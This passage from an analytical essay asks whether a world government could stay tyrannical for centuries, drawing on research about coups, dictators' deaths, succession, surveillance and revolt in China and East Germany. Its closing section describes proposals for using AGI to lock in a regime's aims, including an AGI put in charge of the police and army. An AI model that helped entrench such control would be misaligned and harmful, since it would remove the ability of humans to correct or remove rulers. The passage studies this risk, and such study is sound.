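Caplan thinks the first kind of union can grow into the second. He wrote that Europe might be as unified as the United States within a century, that other regions might copy it, and that the resulting blocs might eventually merge. He also thinks a world environmental agency with real powers could end up running much of its members' domestic policy. Britain's departure from the EU is some evidence that such unions can also shrink.

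Keeping several independent powers makes universal tyranny less likely as well as easier to end. Suppose each of five great powers had an even chance of being totalitarian at some future date. If those chances were independent, the probability that all five would be totalitarian at once would be one in 32, compared with one in two for a single world government. In reality the chances are not independent. The Soviet Union, for example, installed governments like its own across eastern Europe after 1945. But several powers would still be safer than one, unless the only possible outcomes were that all of them became totalitarian or none did.

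Somin thinks that agreements among a few major powers can solve most of the problems that people want a world government to solve. Each power is so large that an agreement would collapse if that power cheated, which gives it a reason not to. He also cites the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which governments cut the pollution that was destroying the ozone layer.

This reasoning applies fairly well to large AI data centres, because a handful of countries control the supply of advanced chips. It applies poorly to a plague that someone could make at home in any of nearly 200 countries, because the major powers would have to force every unwilling government to monitor its people. The more often they did so, the more their treaty would operate like a single authority. Somin warns in the Cato Institute essay that strong global institutions can become a world state without being called one, which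 may make voters slower to object.

Separate governments can also close off escape by treaty. In November 1975 the secret services of Chile, Argentina and several neighbouring countries set up Operation Condor, a pact to share files on exiles and help one another kidnap and kill them. A Uruguayan who had fled to Buenos Aires was no longer safe there. But the pact did not include every government. After Chile's secret police murdered the exiled politician Orlando Letelier with a car bomb in Washington in 1976, the FBI traced the killing to them, and one of their agents pleaded guilty in an American court. If every government had belonged to the pact, no independent police force would have investigated the murder.

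## The death of leaders and coups by insiders

A world ruler without foreign enemies would still depend on other people to command the police, staff the monitoring stations and pass on orders. These people have weapons, information and access to the ruler, so they are usually better placed than anyone else to remove him.

### How authoritarian leaders lose office

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008 other than by natural death or an established procedure, such as an election, a vote by a ruling body or a hereditary succession. He could establish how 303 of them fell.

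| What removed the leader | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders (a coup) | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls any forced removal by insiders a coup, whether or not soldiers take part. In 1987, for example, Tunisia's prime minister, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, had doctors declare the elderly president unfit for office and took his place. Ben Ali had earlier run the country's security police.

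The 68% excludes the many dictators who died of natural causes in office. Other researchers count 79 such deaths between 1946 and 2012, and adding those would cut the insiders' share to roughly 54%. The table also counts leaders rather than regimes, and a regime can outlast its leader. When Leonid Brezhnev and his allies removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, the Communist Party stayed in power.

Svolik traces these coups to a bargain that nobody can enforce. A dictator promises to share power with his allies, but no independent court can hold him to it, and their only real leverage is the threat to remove him. Since they may die if a coup fails, they may tolerate a small grab for power. After several such grabs, he may be too strong for them to stop. Svolik calls a ruler a contested autocrat while his allies can still threaten him, and an established autocrat once they no longer can. Stalin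 became an established autocrat through his purges and ruled until he died of a stroke.

Long-serving rulers fall to coups less often. In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) studied authoritarian leaders in office between 1992 and 2019, excluding monarchs. Of those who had ruled for at least 20 years, 31% died in office, 24% fell to revolts and only 10% fell to coups. Among those who were also at least 65 and held power personally, half died in office.

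A world tyrant who survived his first two decades might have little to fear from his colleagues, but his successor would start out vulnerable to being removed by them. After Stalin died, his colleagues forced out Georgy Malenkov within two years, tried to remove Khrushchev in 1957 and succeeded in 1964.

### What happens when a ruler dies

A dictator's death seldom brings down the regime. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016) conclude in *When Dictators Die* that most changes of leader create an opening for regime change but that a death in office does not. Their Good Authority article, *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, covers 79 natural deaths in office. The regime was still in place the next year in 87% of cases and five years later in 76%, compared with 43% and 32% after other kinds of exit.

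The comparison makes a ruler's death look less dangerous to the regime than it is. A revolt that drives out a ruler often ends the regime too, so low survival after revolts is to be expected. The rulers who died in office had also lasted 16 years on average, compared with seven for the others, so many of them led regimes that were already secure. A better comparison is between the same regimes just after the death and a little later. They had a 13% chance of falling by the year after the death, but only about 3% a year over the following four years. A ruler's death does seem to endanger a regime, but most regimes survive it.

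Kendall-Taylor and Frantz attribute this to the interests of the officials around a dying ruler, who have chosen to support him and could lose their privileges if they fought over his job. The National Interest's *Here's What the Research Says Might Happen If Kim Jong-Un Died* adds that an autocrat's death triggered none of the 30 largest one-year moves towards democracy after the Cold War.

Assassination attempts allow a cleaner test, because luck often decides whether the leader dies. In November 1939 Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded there, because bad weather had stopped him from flying and he had to catch a train. Jones and Olken (2007), in *Hit or Miss?*, collected 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004. They compared the 59 that killed the leader with failed attempts in which the attacker had fired the gun or set off the bomb. The two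 groups of countries looked much alike beforehand, so later differences between them probably came from the leader's death.

After an attempt to assassinate an autocrat, the country was 13 percentage points more likely to become a democracy by the following year if the attempt succeeded than if it failed. Ten years after the attempt the gap was 19 points, but after 20 years it had mostly faded on this measure. Killing a democratic leader made no such difference.

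These results are compatible with Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's. A rise of 13 points still leaves most autocracies in place, and Jones and Olken also found that natural and accidental deaths had much smaller effects than assassinations. Perhaps officials have time to prepare when a ruler falls ill, but not when he is assassinated. Countries where someone tries to kill the ruler may also be less stable already. However, the small effect of natural deaths appeared only in the most extreme autocracies, the group to which a totalitarian regime would belong.

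Assassination is an unreliable way to end tyranny. About three in four serious attempts fail, and Jones and Olken found some evidence that failed attempts slightly reduce the chance of democracy. They conclude that attempts on average move countries only modestly towards democracy, if at all. A world surveillance regime would presumably also catch more assassins before they acted.

### What counts as an ending

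Kendall-Taylor and Frantz define a regime as the group in power and its rules for governing. By that definition, the Soviet and Chinese regimes both outlived their founders' generation, although life under them changed enormously. The releases after Stalin's death began with an amnesty that freed about 1.2 million prisoners, nearly half of those in the camps. Its main sponsor was Lavrenty Beria, who had run the secret police.

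In China, Mao's successor, Hua Guofeng, ordered the arrest of Mao's widow and three of her radical allies within a month of Mao's death. Soldiers from the unit that had guarded Mao carried out the order. The arrests cleared the way for Deng Xiaoping's reforms.

Konstantin Chernenko's death in March 1985, which brought Mikhail Gorbachev to power, shows another limit of the statistics. The Communist Party still governed five years later, so the regime would count as having survived over a five-year period, but the Soviet Union dissolved 21 months after that.

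Replacing a ruler, ending totalitarian rule and ending autocracy are different outcomes. Autocracy ends only when people can remove their rulers. The deaths of Stalin and Mao led to the end of totalitarian rule in the Soviet Union and China. Only Chernenko's death led, indirectly, to the end of an autocracy, and autocracy later returned in Russia.

A dictator's death is much more likely to ease repression than to end the dictatorship. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that repression tends to ease in the five years after an authoritarian leader leaves power, especially if he had ruled personally for 20 years or more. Repression usually rises towards the end of a long reign, so some of the easing may be a return to normal. But democracy followed the exit of only 24% of all leaders who had ruled that long, and only 8% of those who were also at least 65 and ruled personally. Repression does not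 always ease, either. It did not ease in North Korea after Kim Il-sung died in 1994 or after his son Kim Jong-il died in 2011.

### The guardianship dilemma

A ruler needs guards strong enough to protect him, but guards that strong can also remove him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) argues that the problem is less severe than it looks, because a general who seizes the government also inherits its enemies.

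In their model, a general has strength s (his competence multiplied by his resources), the ruler's own defences have strength 1, and the government faces an outside threat of strength T. A coup succeeds with probability s / (s + 1). Whether or not he rebels, the general must then defeat the threat, with probability s / (s + T). His present position is worth b to him, on a scale where ruling is worth 1, and attempting a coup costs him c. He stays loyal if

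T ≥ (s / c) × [s / (s + 1) − (b + c)]

With invented values of s = 4, b = 0.5 and c = 0.1, a coup would succeed 80% of the time, but the general would stay loyal if the threat had a strength of at least 8. He would have only a one-in-three chance of defeating such a threat, so the government he seized would probably fall. Without a threat, he would rebel.

McMahon and Slantchev's "outside" threat can be foreign or domestic. A world ruler would face no foreign armies, and if his surveillance also prevented revolts, his general would have almost nothing to fear after a coup. McMahon and Slantchev set aside a negligible threat as unrealistic, but a successful world tyranny would come close to that case. In the example, the ruler could still keep the general loyal by raising the value of the general's position from 0.5 to 0.7, or by cutting the general's strength from 4 to 1.5. A ruler with no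 serious enemies could probably manage with the weaker army.

Paine, in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, points out that an army may also betray a ruler by declining to defend him against an uprising, particularly if it is competent enough to survive a change of regime. Governments founded by rebels have less trouble with their armies. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, attribute this to a habit of sharing power that leaders and their commanders form while fighting together.

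### Watching the insiders

A ruler could also use surveillance against his own officials. Suppose a coup needs ten people, and each has a 10% chance of giving the plot away, through carelessness or by informing. The plot then has a 35% chance of staying secret. If microphones and cameras raise each person's chance of exposure to 50%, the plot's chance of staying secret falls to about 1 in 1,000. In the model, surveillance would raise c, the general's loss from attempting a coup. If c rose from 0.1 to 0.3 in the example, the general would stay loyal even with no outside threat.

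This protects the ruler from everyone except the people who do the watching. A two-person plot would still escape detection one time in four at the higher rate, and the head of the surveillance agency would have much better odds. He would know from the recordings which ministers were unhappy, could approach them safely, and could delete the evidence.

The ruler could not check on the surveillance agency's chief by viewing the recordings himself. If 200 senior officials are awake for 16 hours a day, they produce 3,200 hours of recordings daily, so somebody else has to choose what the ruler sees. Software might choose, but then somebody would control the software. The chief would also know more than the ruler about how dangerous the regime's enemies were. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, this difference in knowledge makes coups possible. A ruler who overestimates a threat gives his general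 too many resources, and the general, who knows the threat is small, can use them against the ruler.

Khrushchev's fall in 1964 shows how insiders can remove a leader. The head of the KGB, Vladimir Semichastny, joined the plot. A bodyguard of one of the plotters warned Khrushchev's son, but Khrushchev only asked a colleague to look into it and then went on holiday. When the plotters called him back to Moscow, Semichastny met his plane.

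In October 1979 Kim Jae-gyu, the head of South Korea's intelligence agency, shot President Park Chung-hee dead at dinner. Kim did not take power. General Chun Doo-hwan, who ran a separate military security agency, led the murder investigation and used that position to seize control of the army in December. South Korea remained a dictatorship for most of the next decade.

Rulers have traditionally protected themselves from their surveillance chiefs in two ways. One is to replace them often. Stalin executed two of his former secret-police chiefs, Genrikh Yagoda and Nikolai Yezhov. The other is to set several armed agencies against one another. Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D'état* reports that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who do this. Having a separate army also helped Stalin's heirs, who feared Beria. His police guarded the Kremlin, so they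 had army officers arrest him in June 1953. If a world government had only one armed service and the surveillance chief ran it, his colleagues would have no other force to use against him.

### Heirs and succession rules

Naming an heir could make the succession clear, but most dictators avoid it because the heir can build a following and take over early, and rivals may rebel against the choice. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz cite Egypt, where many observers think Hosni Mubarak's plan to hand power to his son Gamal caused the discontent among the elite that helped bring him down in 2011. They also cite Zimbabwe, where the army removed Robert Mugabe when he seemed to be preparing the way for his wife, Grace.

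In Kazakhstan, Nursultan Nazarbayev handed the presidency to his chosen successor, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, in 2019 but kept control of the Security Council. During mass protests in January 2022, Tokayev forced him out of that role and had the intelligence chief, Karim Massimov, arrested.

Parties can manage succession better than individuals can. Each Mexican president under the Institutional Revolutionary Party served a single six-year term and chose the next candidate, and the party and its predecessors governed for 71 years. Svolik argues that regular committees and formal rules help a ruler's allies notice when he is trying to take more than his share of power. But the rules still depend on the allies' willingness to defend them. China limited its presidents to two terms in 1982, and its legislature abolished the limit in 2018, which let Xi Jinping stay on.

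Institutions seem to help regimes survive a leader's death. According to Good Authority, 22% of highly personal dictatorships collapsed when the leader died, compared with 6% of dictatorships with a strong party or similar institutions. But the institutions that would preserve a tyrant's regime after his death also limit his power while he lives.

Hereditary succession gives officials an agreed candidate and gives the heir a reason to wait for power. The Assad family in Syria managed such a succession with little time to prepare. Hafez al-Assad had groomed his eldest son, Basil, to succeed him, but Basil died in a car accident in 1994. Hafez then recalled his second son, Bashar, from training as an eye doctor in London, and spent his last years removing possible challengers. Bashar took over in 2000 and ruled until rebels drove him out in December 2024, 54 years after his father had seized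 power.

Heirs do not necessarily inherit a founder's skill. One reader of Caplan's summary on Econlib noted that the children of formidable rulers tend to be less formidable than their parents, and suggested that human cloning might solve this problem. But a clone would share only the founder's genes, and growing up in a palace might make him a very different ruler from a founder who had to fight for power.

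The next table shows how the risk accumulates if rulers last 20 years on average and every reign ends in a natural death. It leaves out all other dangers to the regime.

| Chance that a ruler's death ends the regime | Chance of surviving 5 deaths (100 years) | Chance of surviving 50 deaths (1,000 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 22% (highly personal dictatorships) | 29% | 4 in a million |
| 13% (average of the 79 cases) | 50% | 1 in 1,000 |
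| 6% (strong institutions) | 73% | 5% |
| 1.4% | 93% | 49% |

### Longer lives

Rulers have long tried to avoid the problem by prolonging their lives. 80,000 Hours mentions Chinese emperors who drank supposed elixirs of immortality, some probably poisonous, and Kim Il-sung, who received blood transfusions from young North Koreans. Nazarbayev spent millions in public money on longevity research that reportedly produced only a yogurt drink.

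An effective treatment for ageing could make long tyrannies much more likely. With a 13% risk of collapse at each ruler's death, a regime would have about a 25% chance of surviving for 1,000 years if each ruler lasted 100 years, but only about a 0.1% chance if each lasted 20. Caplan thinks the great technological danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession. Some evidence supports him. Treisman (2015) finds that rising incomes tend to lead to democratic breakthroughs only after the dictator in office has gone, and that long-serving rulers are rarely reformers.

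One rebuttal is that a cure for ageing would not prevent coups. If a ruler who never aged still had a 3% chance of losing power each year, he would have an even chance of lasting 23 years and a 5% chance of lasting 100. This rebuttal works well for ordinary dictators but is weaker for established autocrats, for whom death is often the main remaining threat.

An ageless ruler might also have more impatient deputies. An ambitious minister of 50 can wait for a ruler of 80 to die, but if the ruler will never grow old, the minister has to remove him or give up on succeeding him. But officials sometimes desert a dying ruler because he can no longer promise them anything, and an ageless ruler would not have that problem. Nobody yet knows which effect would be larger.

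Supporters of life extension can also point out that denying the treatment to everyone would lead to the deaths of many ordinary people. Early treatments would probably add only a few years of life. If the average reign lengthened from 20 years to 25, the number of leaders' deaths in 1,000 years would fall from 50 to 40. A regime with a 13% risk of falling at each death would still have less than a 1% chance of surviving them all.

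### Whether surveillance closes this exit

Surveillance could make coups by generals and ministers much rarer, but it could also make the surveillance chief more dangerous. It would not keep the ruler alive, and it would be unreliable for predicting what his successor would do. Gorbachev, for example, rose through a party that had been assessing him for 30 years. Yuri Andropov, who had run the KGB for 15 years, promoted Gorbachev's career, and the KGB's head in 1985 supported his election as leader.

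Gorbachev meant his reforms to strengthen Soviet socialism, but they helped end it. Treisman's *Democracy by mistake* examined every move to democracy since 1800 and found that in more than two thirds of cases, rulers had weakened their own hold on power by mistake rather than choosing democracy. Cameras could expose a secret liberal among the candidates for leader, but they could not identify a loyal official who would later misjudge a reform.

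Four rulers of lasting totalitarian regimes have died in office with their power intact: Stalin, Mao, Kim Il-sung and Kim Jong-il. Totalitarian rule ended after two of those deaths. If each ruler's death had an even chance of ending totalitarian rule, the regime would have only a 3% chance of outlasting five rulers. Four cases are too few to establish that rate, and successors with no richer country to envy might have less reason to change course. But even if the chance were only 10% per death, the regime would have a 59% chance of outlasting five rulers and about a 0.5% chance of outlasting 50. Surveillance alone might therefore help totalitarian rule last for a century or more, but probably not for 1,000 years, as long as human rulers kept dying and their successors could change course.

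## Popular revolt under heavy surveillance

Dictators have more to fear from mass protests than they used to. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020), in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, look at how whole regimes ended, whereas Milan Svolik counted the fall of individual leaders. Of the 198 dictatorships that fell between 1946 and 2000, coups ended about a third and protests 16%. Of those that fell between 2001 and 2017, coups ended only about 9% and protests 23%. Elections ended about as many as protests did, and many of those elections took place amid mass protests. So a world ruler who had made coups nearly impossible would still have to worry about popular revolt.

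### How a revolt grows

People who dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) distinguishes a person's private preference, which he would reveal in a secret ballot, from the public preference he shows to neighbours and officials. In Kuran's model, each person weighs the rewards and punishments for taking a side in public against the discomfort of pretending. He ignores the chance of changing the government, because his choice hardly affects the outcome. As the opposition grows, joining it becomes more attractive, until someone who privately supports it stops pretending. That makes the opposition slightly larger, which may be enough to bring in somebody more timid.

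Suppose 1,000 adults live in a town and 900 of them want a new government. Those 900 differ only in how many other protesters each must see before joining.

| People who join | Protesters they must see first | Total in the square |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 10 |
| 40 | 10 | 50 |
| 150 | 50 | 200 |
| 400 | 200 | 600 |
| 300 | 600 | 900 |

Ten people start, and eventually all 900 are in the square. If the police arrest three of the first ten the night before, only seven turn up. The next 40 need to see ten, so they stay at home, and so does everyone after them. By arresting 0.3% of the town, the police have cut the crowd from 900 to seven, although the other 890 dislike the government as much as before.

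Monitoring can have the same result without any arrests. If cameras make the second group nervous enough to wait for 20 protesters instead of ten, the protest stops at ten people.

The example also suggests why revolutions surprise people. Seven protesters in a square look the same whether 900 people are ready to join them or nobody is. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah fled Iran, the CIA judged his position very secure. In June 1978, the Shah thought the demonstrators belonged to a fanatical fringe. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who would soon replace him, privately told associates that spring that the Shah would probably survive.

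Kuran's theory is hard to test, because nobody can measure these thresholds before a revolt, and afterwards people have reason to exaggerate how much they always hated the old government. But it implies that an unpopular ruler can stay in power as long as he keeps the first few protesters off the streets.

### Deterrence, information and cost

Surveillance could protect a ruler from revolt by preventing protests, by telling him how discontented people really are, or by making repression easier. Evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the others.

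Knowing whom to arrest can greatly reduce the number of arrests police need to make. If the police in the invented town knew that ten residents were ready to go first, but not who they were, they would have to arrest about 300 people at random to catch three of the ten on average. Arrests on that scale might turn the rest of the town against them. With a reliable list of names, they could catch three by arresting only those three.

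Kuran told the online magazine Persuasion that revolutions would not surprise anyone if people's preferences were "written on their foreheads". But cameras and microphones record only what people do and say, and people who know they are being watched have more reason to pretend. A visible system may therefore deter protest well but give the ruler a poor idea of what people think, while a hidden one would give him better information but frighten fewer people. Bostrom's freedom tags, worn around the neck, would be highly visible.

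### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence that surveillance prevents protest comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). The paper matches records of 9,267 episodes of local unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with police purchases of facial-recognition software in each prefecture, the level of government between provinces and counties.

Police buy more facial recognition software after unrest, so places with a lot of it might look restless even if it worked. To avoid this problem, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects whether people protest but does not depend on what the police have bought. They used an algorithm to choose from 18 weather measures and their combinations those that best predicted unrest on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. They then checked whether the same protest-favouring weather led to less unrest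 in prefectures whose police already had more facial recognition.

An increase of one standard deviation in the police's stock of facial-recognition contracts cut the effect of favourable weather on unrest by about a quarter. Where the police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, it cut the effect by about half. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, presumably because someone still had to identify the people in the pictures. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference either, so the result probably doesn't just reflect richer or better-run local governments.

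The estimate of a quarter is not very precise. It falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance in the simplest analysis, but meets it once Beraja and colleagues adjust for population. Only about a quarter of the episodes were protests, and the rest were demands and threats. The records come from news reports about China, which censors its press, though a separate count based on Radio Free Asia gave similar totals. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

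They also found that police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after an episode of unrest. The companies that won these contracts went on to develop more software, some of which they sold abroad. A failed protest may therefore make the next one harder. A world government could quickly supply every region with whatever equipment had worked against the last rebellion.

### Cheaper repression

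A dictator who cannot tell radicals from moderates has to keep moderates reasonably content, usually by spending on services that benefit everyone. In the invented town, better pensions might persuade the second and third groups to stay at home even if the first ten protested. Xu (2020) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that digital surveillance lets a dictator arrest the radicals and spend less on everybody else.

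Xu tested this on China's Golden Shield Project, a police network that the central government approved in 2001. It links population records to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and stations. If someone on a watch list buys a train ticket to Beijing to present a petition, for example, the system alerts the local police, who can stop the trip.

About 40 prefectures had completed the first phase of the Golden Shield by 2005. Xu compared county governments there with those in some 280 other prefectures, before and after 2005. Depending on the method, the counties with completed systems spent between 3.6% and 11.6% more on police, prosecutors and courts. Their spending on welfare and farming grew more slowly than elsewhere. This shortfall was larger than the extra security spending, so the extra security spending alone cannot explain it.

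The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties. Recorded political detentions there nearly doubled relative to other counties, but this was only about 60 more a year across all the pilot counties. Such a small increase fits the theory, since a government that knows whom to arrest does not need to arrest many people.

Better information did not make these governments more generous. Xu's results suggest that Chinese officials used this system mainly to find opponents. They may also, to some extent, use online monitoring to learn what people want and adjust their policies, as some scholars had expected dictators to do.

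The figures are imperfect because the security budgets also paid for ordinary policing, and the list of prisoners, which draws on reports from human rights groups, misses many cases. By 2017 the difference in detentions between pilot counties and the others had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most of the dissidents, or that people had learned to hide from the cameras. The first explanation would mean that surveillance had worked so well that arrests were no longer necessary, and the second that it was becoming less effective. The data cannot show which happened, but the answer matters for whether surveillance could keep a regime in power for centuries.

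### Whether watched regimes last longer

A regime can face fewer protests without lasting longer, because most protests never threaten its survival. Frantz and colleagues studied both protests and regime survival in dictatorships worldwide between 2001 and 2017. They built an index of digital repression from expert ratings of six practices, including social media monitoring, social media censorship and internet shutdowns. When a dictatorship's score rose, its risk of protest tended to fall the following year.

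Higher scores were also associated with more torture and political imprisonment. Rulers who could watch people online seem to have used the information to target violence rather than replace it.

Frantz and colleagues found that dictatorships with more digital repression lasted slightly longer, but the association was small and not statistically significant. Few regimes fall in any 17-year period, so the study could have missed a real effect. Their index of digital repression also combines surveillance with censorship, so even a clear result would not have shown that surveillance itself keeps a regime in power.

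Tunisia counts against the idea that digital repression makes a regime safe. Only North Korea and Turkmenistan had higher average scores on the index. Yet Tunisia's president, the former security chief Ben Ali, fled the country in January 2011, less than a month after mass protests began.

Frantz and colleagues give Cambodia as an example of success. After a fraudulent election in 2013, the government temporarily blocked Facebook, set up a team to monitor the internet and gave itself more control over telephone companies. Anti-government protests peaked at 36 in 2014 and fell to one in 2017. But the government had also used brute force against the protesters, so it is unclear from this case how much of the decline was due to monitoring.

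The political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who has compiled a worldwide record of mass campaigns against governments, has found that in the 2010s these campaigns became more common but less likely to succeed. Protest could still have become a more common cause of regime collapse. If the number of campaigns triples and the success rate halves, the number of successes rises by half.

Surveillance may explain part of the fall in success, but there are other plausible causes. Social media let people gather a crowd in days without first building the organisations that older movements depended on, and such crowds may be harder to sustain. Chenoweth also points out that recent campaigns have tended to be smaller and to rely heavily on street demonstrations, neglecting strikes and other ways of withdrawing cooperation.

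### East Germany in 1989

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about one spy for every 66 citizens, according to an estimate that Frantz and colleagues cite. On 31 August 1989 its head, Erich Mielke, asked his regional commanders whether an uprising like that of June 1953 was about to break out. One of them said it would not, because they were there to prevent it, but the Berlin Wall opened ten weeks later.

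Mielke's question shows that he was worried. The Stasi had collected plenty of evidence of discontent and had placed informers in most of the opposition groups. So the regime's fall was not due to a police failure to identify its critics.

On 9 October a very large crowd marched through Leipzig after the weekly prayers for peace. The authorities had assembled armed police, soldiers and workers' militia, and many of the marchers feared a massacre. Local party officials and commanders, who had no clear order from Berlin, held their forces back. In Kuran's terms, people who had been waiting to see whether protest was safe now saw that it was. Even larger crowds marched in the following weeks.

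The Soviet Union also made a difference. Its tanks had crushed the East German uprising of 1953, but in 1989 its troops there stayed in their barracks. A world government would have no foreign patron to withdraw its support, though its local commanders could still hesitate to use force.

Street protest toppled several of eastern Europe's communist governments in the autumn of 1989, as Hall noted in *Theories of Collective Action and Revolution* (2000). Romanian government forces killed protesters in the city of Timișoara that December, but within a week the army had changed sides and the dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, had fled the capital.

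A commander's refusal to act against a protest does not always save it. In Beijing in 1989, the general commanding one army sent against demonstrators would not lead his troops into the city. His superiors replaced him, and other officers carried out the orders in June, killing many people. A commander who disobeys therefore needs enough others to disobey too. Officers also hide their opinions, so each may wrongly believe he is the only one with doubts.

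### The people behind the cameras

A world government would need about 126 million spies to have as many per person as East Germany did. Digital equipment could reduce that number. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police forces hired fewer officers in the year after they bought facial recognition, and that more of the new recruits did desk work. A force with fewer patrol officers has fewer people who might sympathise with a crowd.

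But China's surveillance still relies on many people. In *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that it depends above all on the Communist Party's organisation, including police officers, neighbourhood officials and ordinary citizens who inform on others. Technology makes these people more effective, but in his view the party could not manage without them. Deng, Demes and Chen, in *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, similarly describe how China has merged digital technology with grassroots organisations. A world government that took over a continent could install cameras fairly quickly, but it might need decades to recruit loyal informers in every neighbourhood.

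Human informers also do lasting damage. The economists Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch studied the effects of Stasi spying by comparing neighbouring counties on either side of East German district borders. The number of informers depended partly on decisions at district level, so similar counties could have very different numbers. Long after reunification, people in the more heavily watched counties trusted one another less, took less part in politics and were worse off economically.

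Distrust among neighbours could both help and harm a ruler. People who do not trust each other will struggle to organise a revolt, but they will also do less business together. The economic loss would matter less to a world government, which would have no richer rival.

Digital surveillance may avoid some of this damage. In a talk listed in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), Xu reported, based on experiments and survey data from China, that digital monitoring and human informers both discourage political participation. Xu argued that digital monitoring can expand quickly without much resistance because it intrudes less on people's lives.

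However, people may get used to surveillance. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue that monitoring at first makes Chinese citizens follow everyday rules more closely, because they watch themselves and one another. The effect fades as they grow accustomed to the monitoring and learn how risky breaking a rule really is. Jaywalking is much less dangerous than rebellion, so fear of a prison camp might fade more slowly. A regime could also renew that fear with occasional arrests, which surveillance makes easy.

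### From Chinese counties to the world

Both Chinese studies compare places with more surveillance and places with less during the same period. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the equipment, because it removes the effect of anything that happens to the whole country at once, such as a recession or a change of leader. But revolutions often begin with such a national shock. The studies therefore show that surveillance can reduce local unrest in ordinary times, but they don't show that it would hold back a nationwide revolt.

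Comparisons between neighbouring places can also exaggerate how much surveillance reduces unrest. If facial recognition in one city leads some people to protest in the next one instead, the difference between the two cities overstates the fall in total unrest. A global system would leave protesters no unwatched city to move to, but nobody has yet observed unrest under quite those conditions.

China came closer to a national test in November 2022. After a fatal fire in Urumqi, people in many cities protested against Covid-19 restrictions, some holding up blank sheets of paper. The cameras did not stop the protests from spreading, but police used phone data and facial recognition to trace some participants afterwards, and the protests soon ended. The government dropped most of the restrictions in December, though by then the virus was also spreading too fast to contain. The regime survived,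 partly because it gave the protesters much of what they wanted.

A world government would have some advantages over a national one in suppressing revolts. It could send soldiers from another continent who did not speak the protesters' language and had no relatives in the crowd. It could also keep news of a local revolt from reaching other regions, whereas many East Germans had watched their own country's protests on West German television. But it would have to prevent revolts among 8.3 billion people, in thousands of languages, and a successful revolt anywhere might show everyone else that the regime was weak.

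The remaining danger depends on both the police and the army. Suppose, with invented figures, that a world regime faces one attempt a year that could grow into a general revolt if the police miss it, and that half of the missed attempts bring the regime down. If the police stop 99% of attempts, revolt has a 0.5% chance of ending the regime each year, and the regime has only about a 0.7% chance of surviving this danger for 1,000 years. If they stop 99.9%, its chance of surviving rises to 61%. More obedient troops could have the same effect as better detection. The chance would also be 61% if the police still stopped only 99% but soldiers, or machines that replaced them, were reliable enough to defeat 19 in 20 of the revolts that got through.

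## Using AI to keep a regime's aims fixed

A world regime run by people has two weaknesses that surveillance cannot remove. Soldiers and officials may refuse orders, and new rulers may want something different from the old ones. The strongest case for permanent tyranny is that advanced AI could remove both weaknesses by enforcing orders without refusing and succeeding the rulers without changing their aims.

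Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make this case in the most detail in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create an institution that used AGI, and let it defend itself, it could pursue almost any aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They claim that this is feasible, but not that it is likely.

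William MacAskill builds on their work in his 2025 essay for Forethought, which reduces the method to a short recipe:

1. A dominant power writes a constitution and trains an AGI whose goal is to enforce it.
2. It puts the AGI in charge of the police and army, or builds every police and military machine to obey the constitution.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places.
4. It reloads the original AGI from time to time, to check newer systems that have learned and changed since.

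MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. The method is simplest for a power with no serious rivals, such as a world government.

### Storing the aims

A written text leaves out most of what its writers thought. Finnveden and colleagues point out that nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about technologies they never imagined. An AGI could question a regime's founders at length about hard cases, and the regime could then preserve the AGI itself.

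Digital records decay too, but a computer can repair them by comparing several copies and keeping whatever most of them contain. Suppose each copy of each bit (a single 0 or 1) has a 1% chance of going wrong in a year, which is far worse than real hardware. If a computer compares and repairs 21 copies every year, the chance of any error in a 100-page constitution after a million years is about 1 in 16,000. An AI model with a trillion parameters contains about eight million times as many bits, but with 31 copies its chance of an error over the same period would be slightly lower.

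This arithmetic assumes that faults occur in each copy independently. A fire can destroy every copy in a building, so the regime would have to spread them around the world. Error correction also doesn't protect against someone with the authority to edit every copy.

Past constitutions rarely failed for lack of an accurate copy. The Nazis never formally repealed Germany's constitution of 1919, and anyone could have looked up what it said about civil liberties.

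### Applying old aims to new cases

Suppose a regime founded to prevent engineered plagues forbids anyone to make dangerous viruses. Fifty years later, doctors want to treat cancer with a modified virus, which the founders never discussed. To settle such a question, Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting up several copies of the original AGI, giving each the evidence in a different order, and letting them compare conclusions. If their conclusions depend on the order, the regime knows something has gone wrong.

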